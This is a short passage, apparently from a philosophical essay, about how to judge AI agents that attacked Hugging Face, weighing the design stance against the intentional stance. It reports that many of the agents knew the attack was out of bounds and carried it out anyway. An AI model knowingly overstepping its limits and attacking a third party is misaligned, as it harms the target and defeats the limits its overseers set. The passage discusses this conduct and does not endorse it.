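The choice of stance most affects how we judge the agents. From the design stance, they were a product that training had made worse. From the intentional stance, many of them knew that the attack was out of bounds and went ahead anyway, which would be damning in a person. But Hugging Face would have reason to resent them only if they could also understand its complaint, and the few that held back don't show that the rest could understand it.
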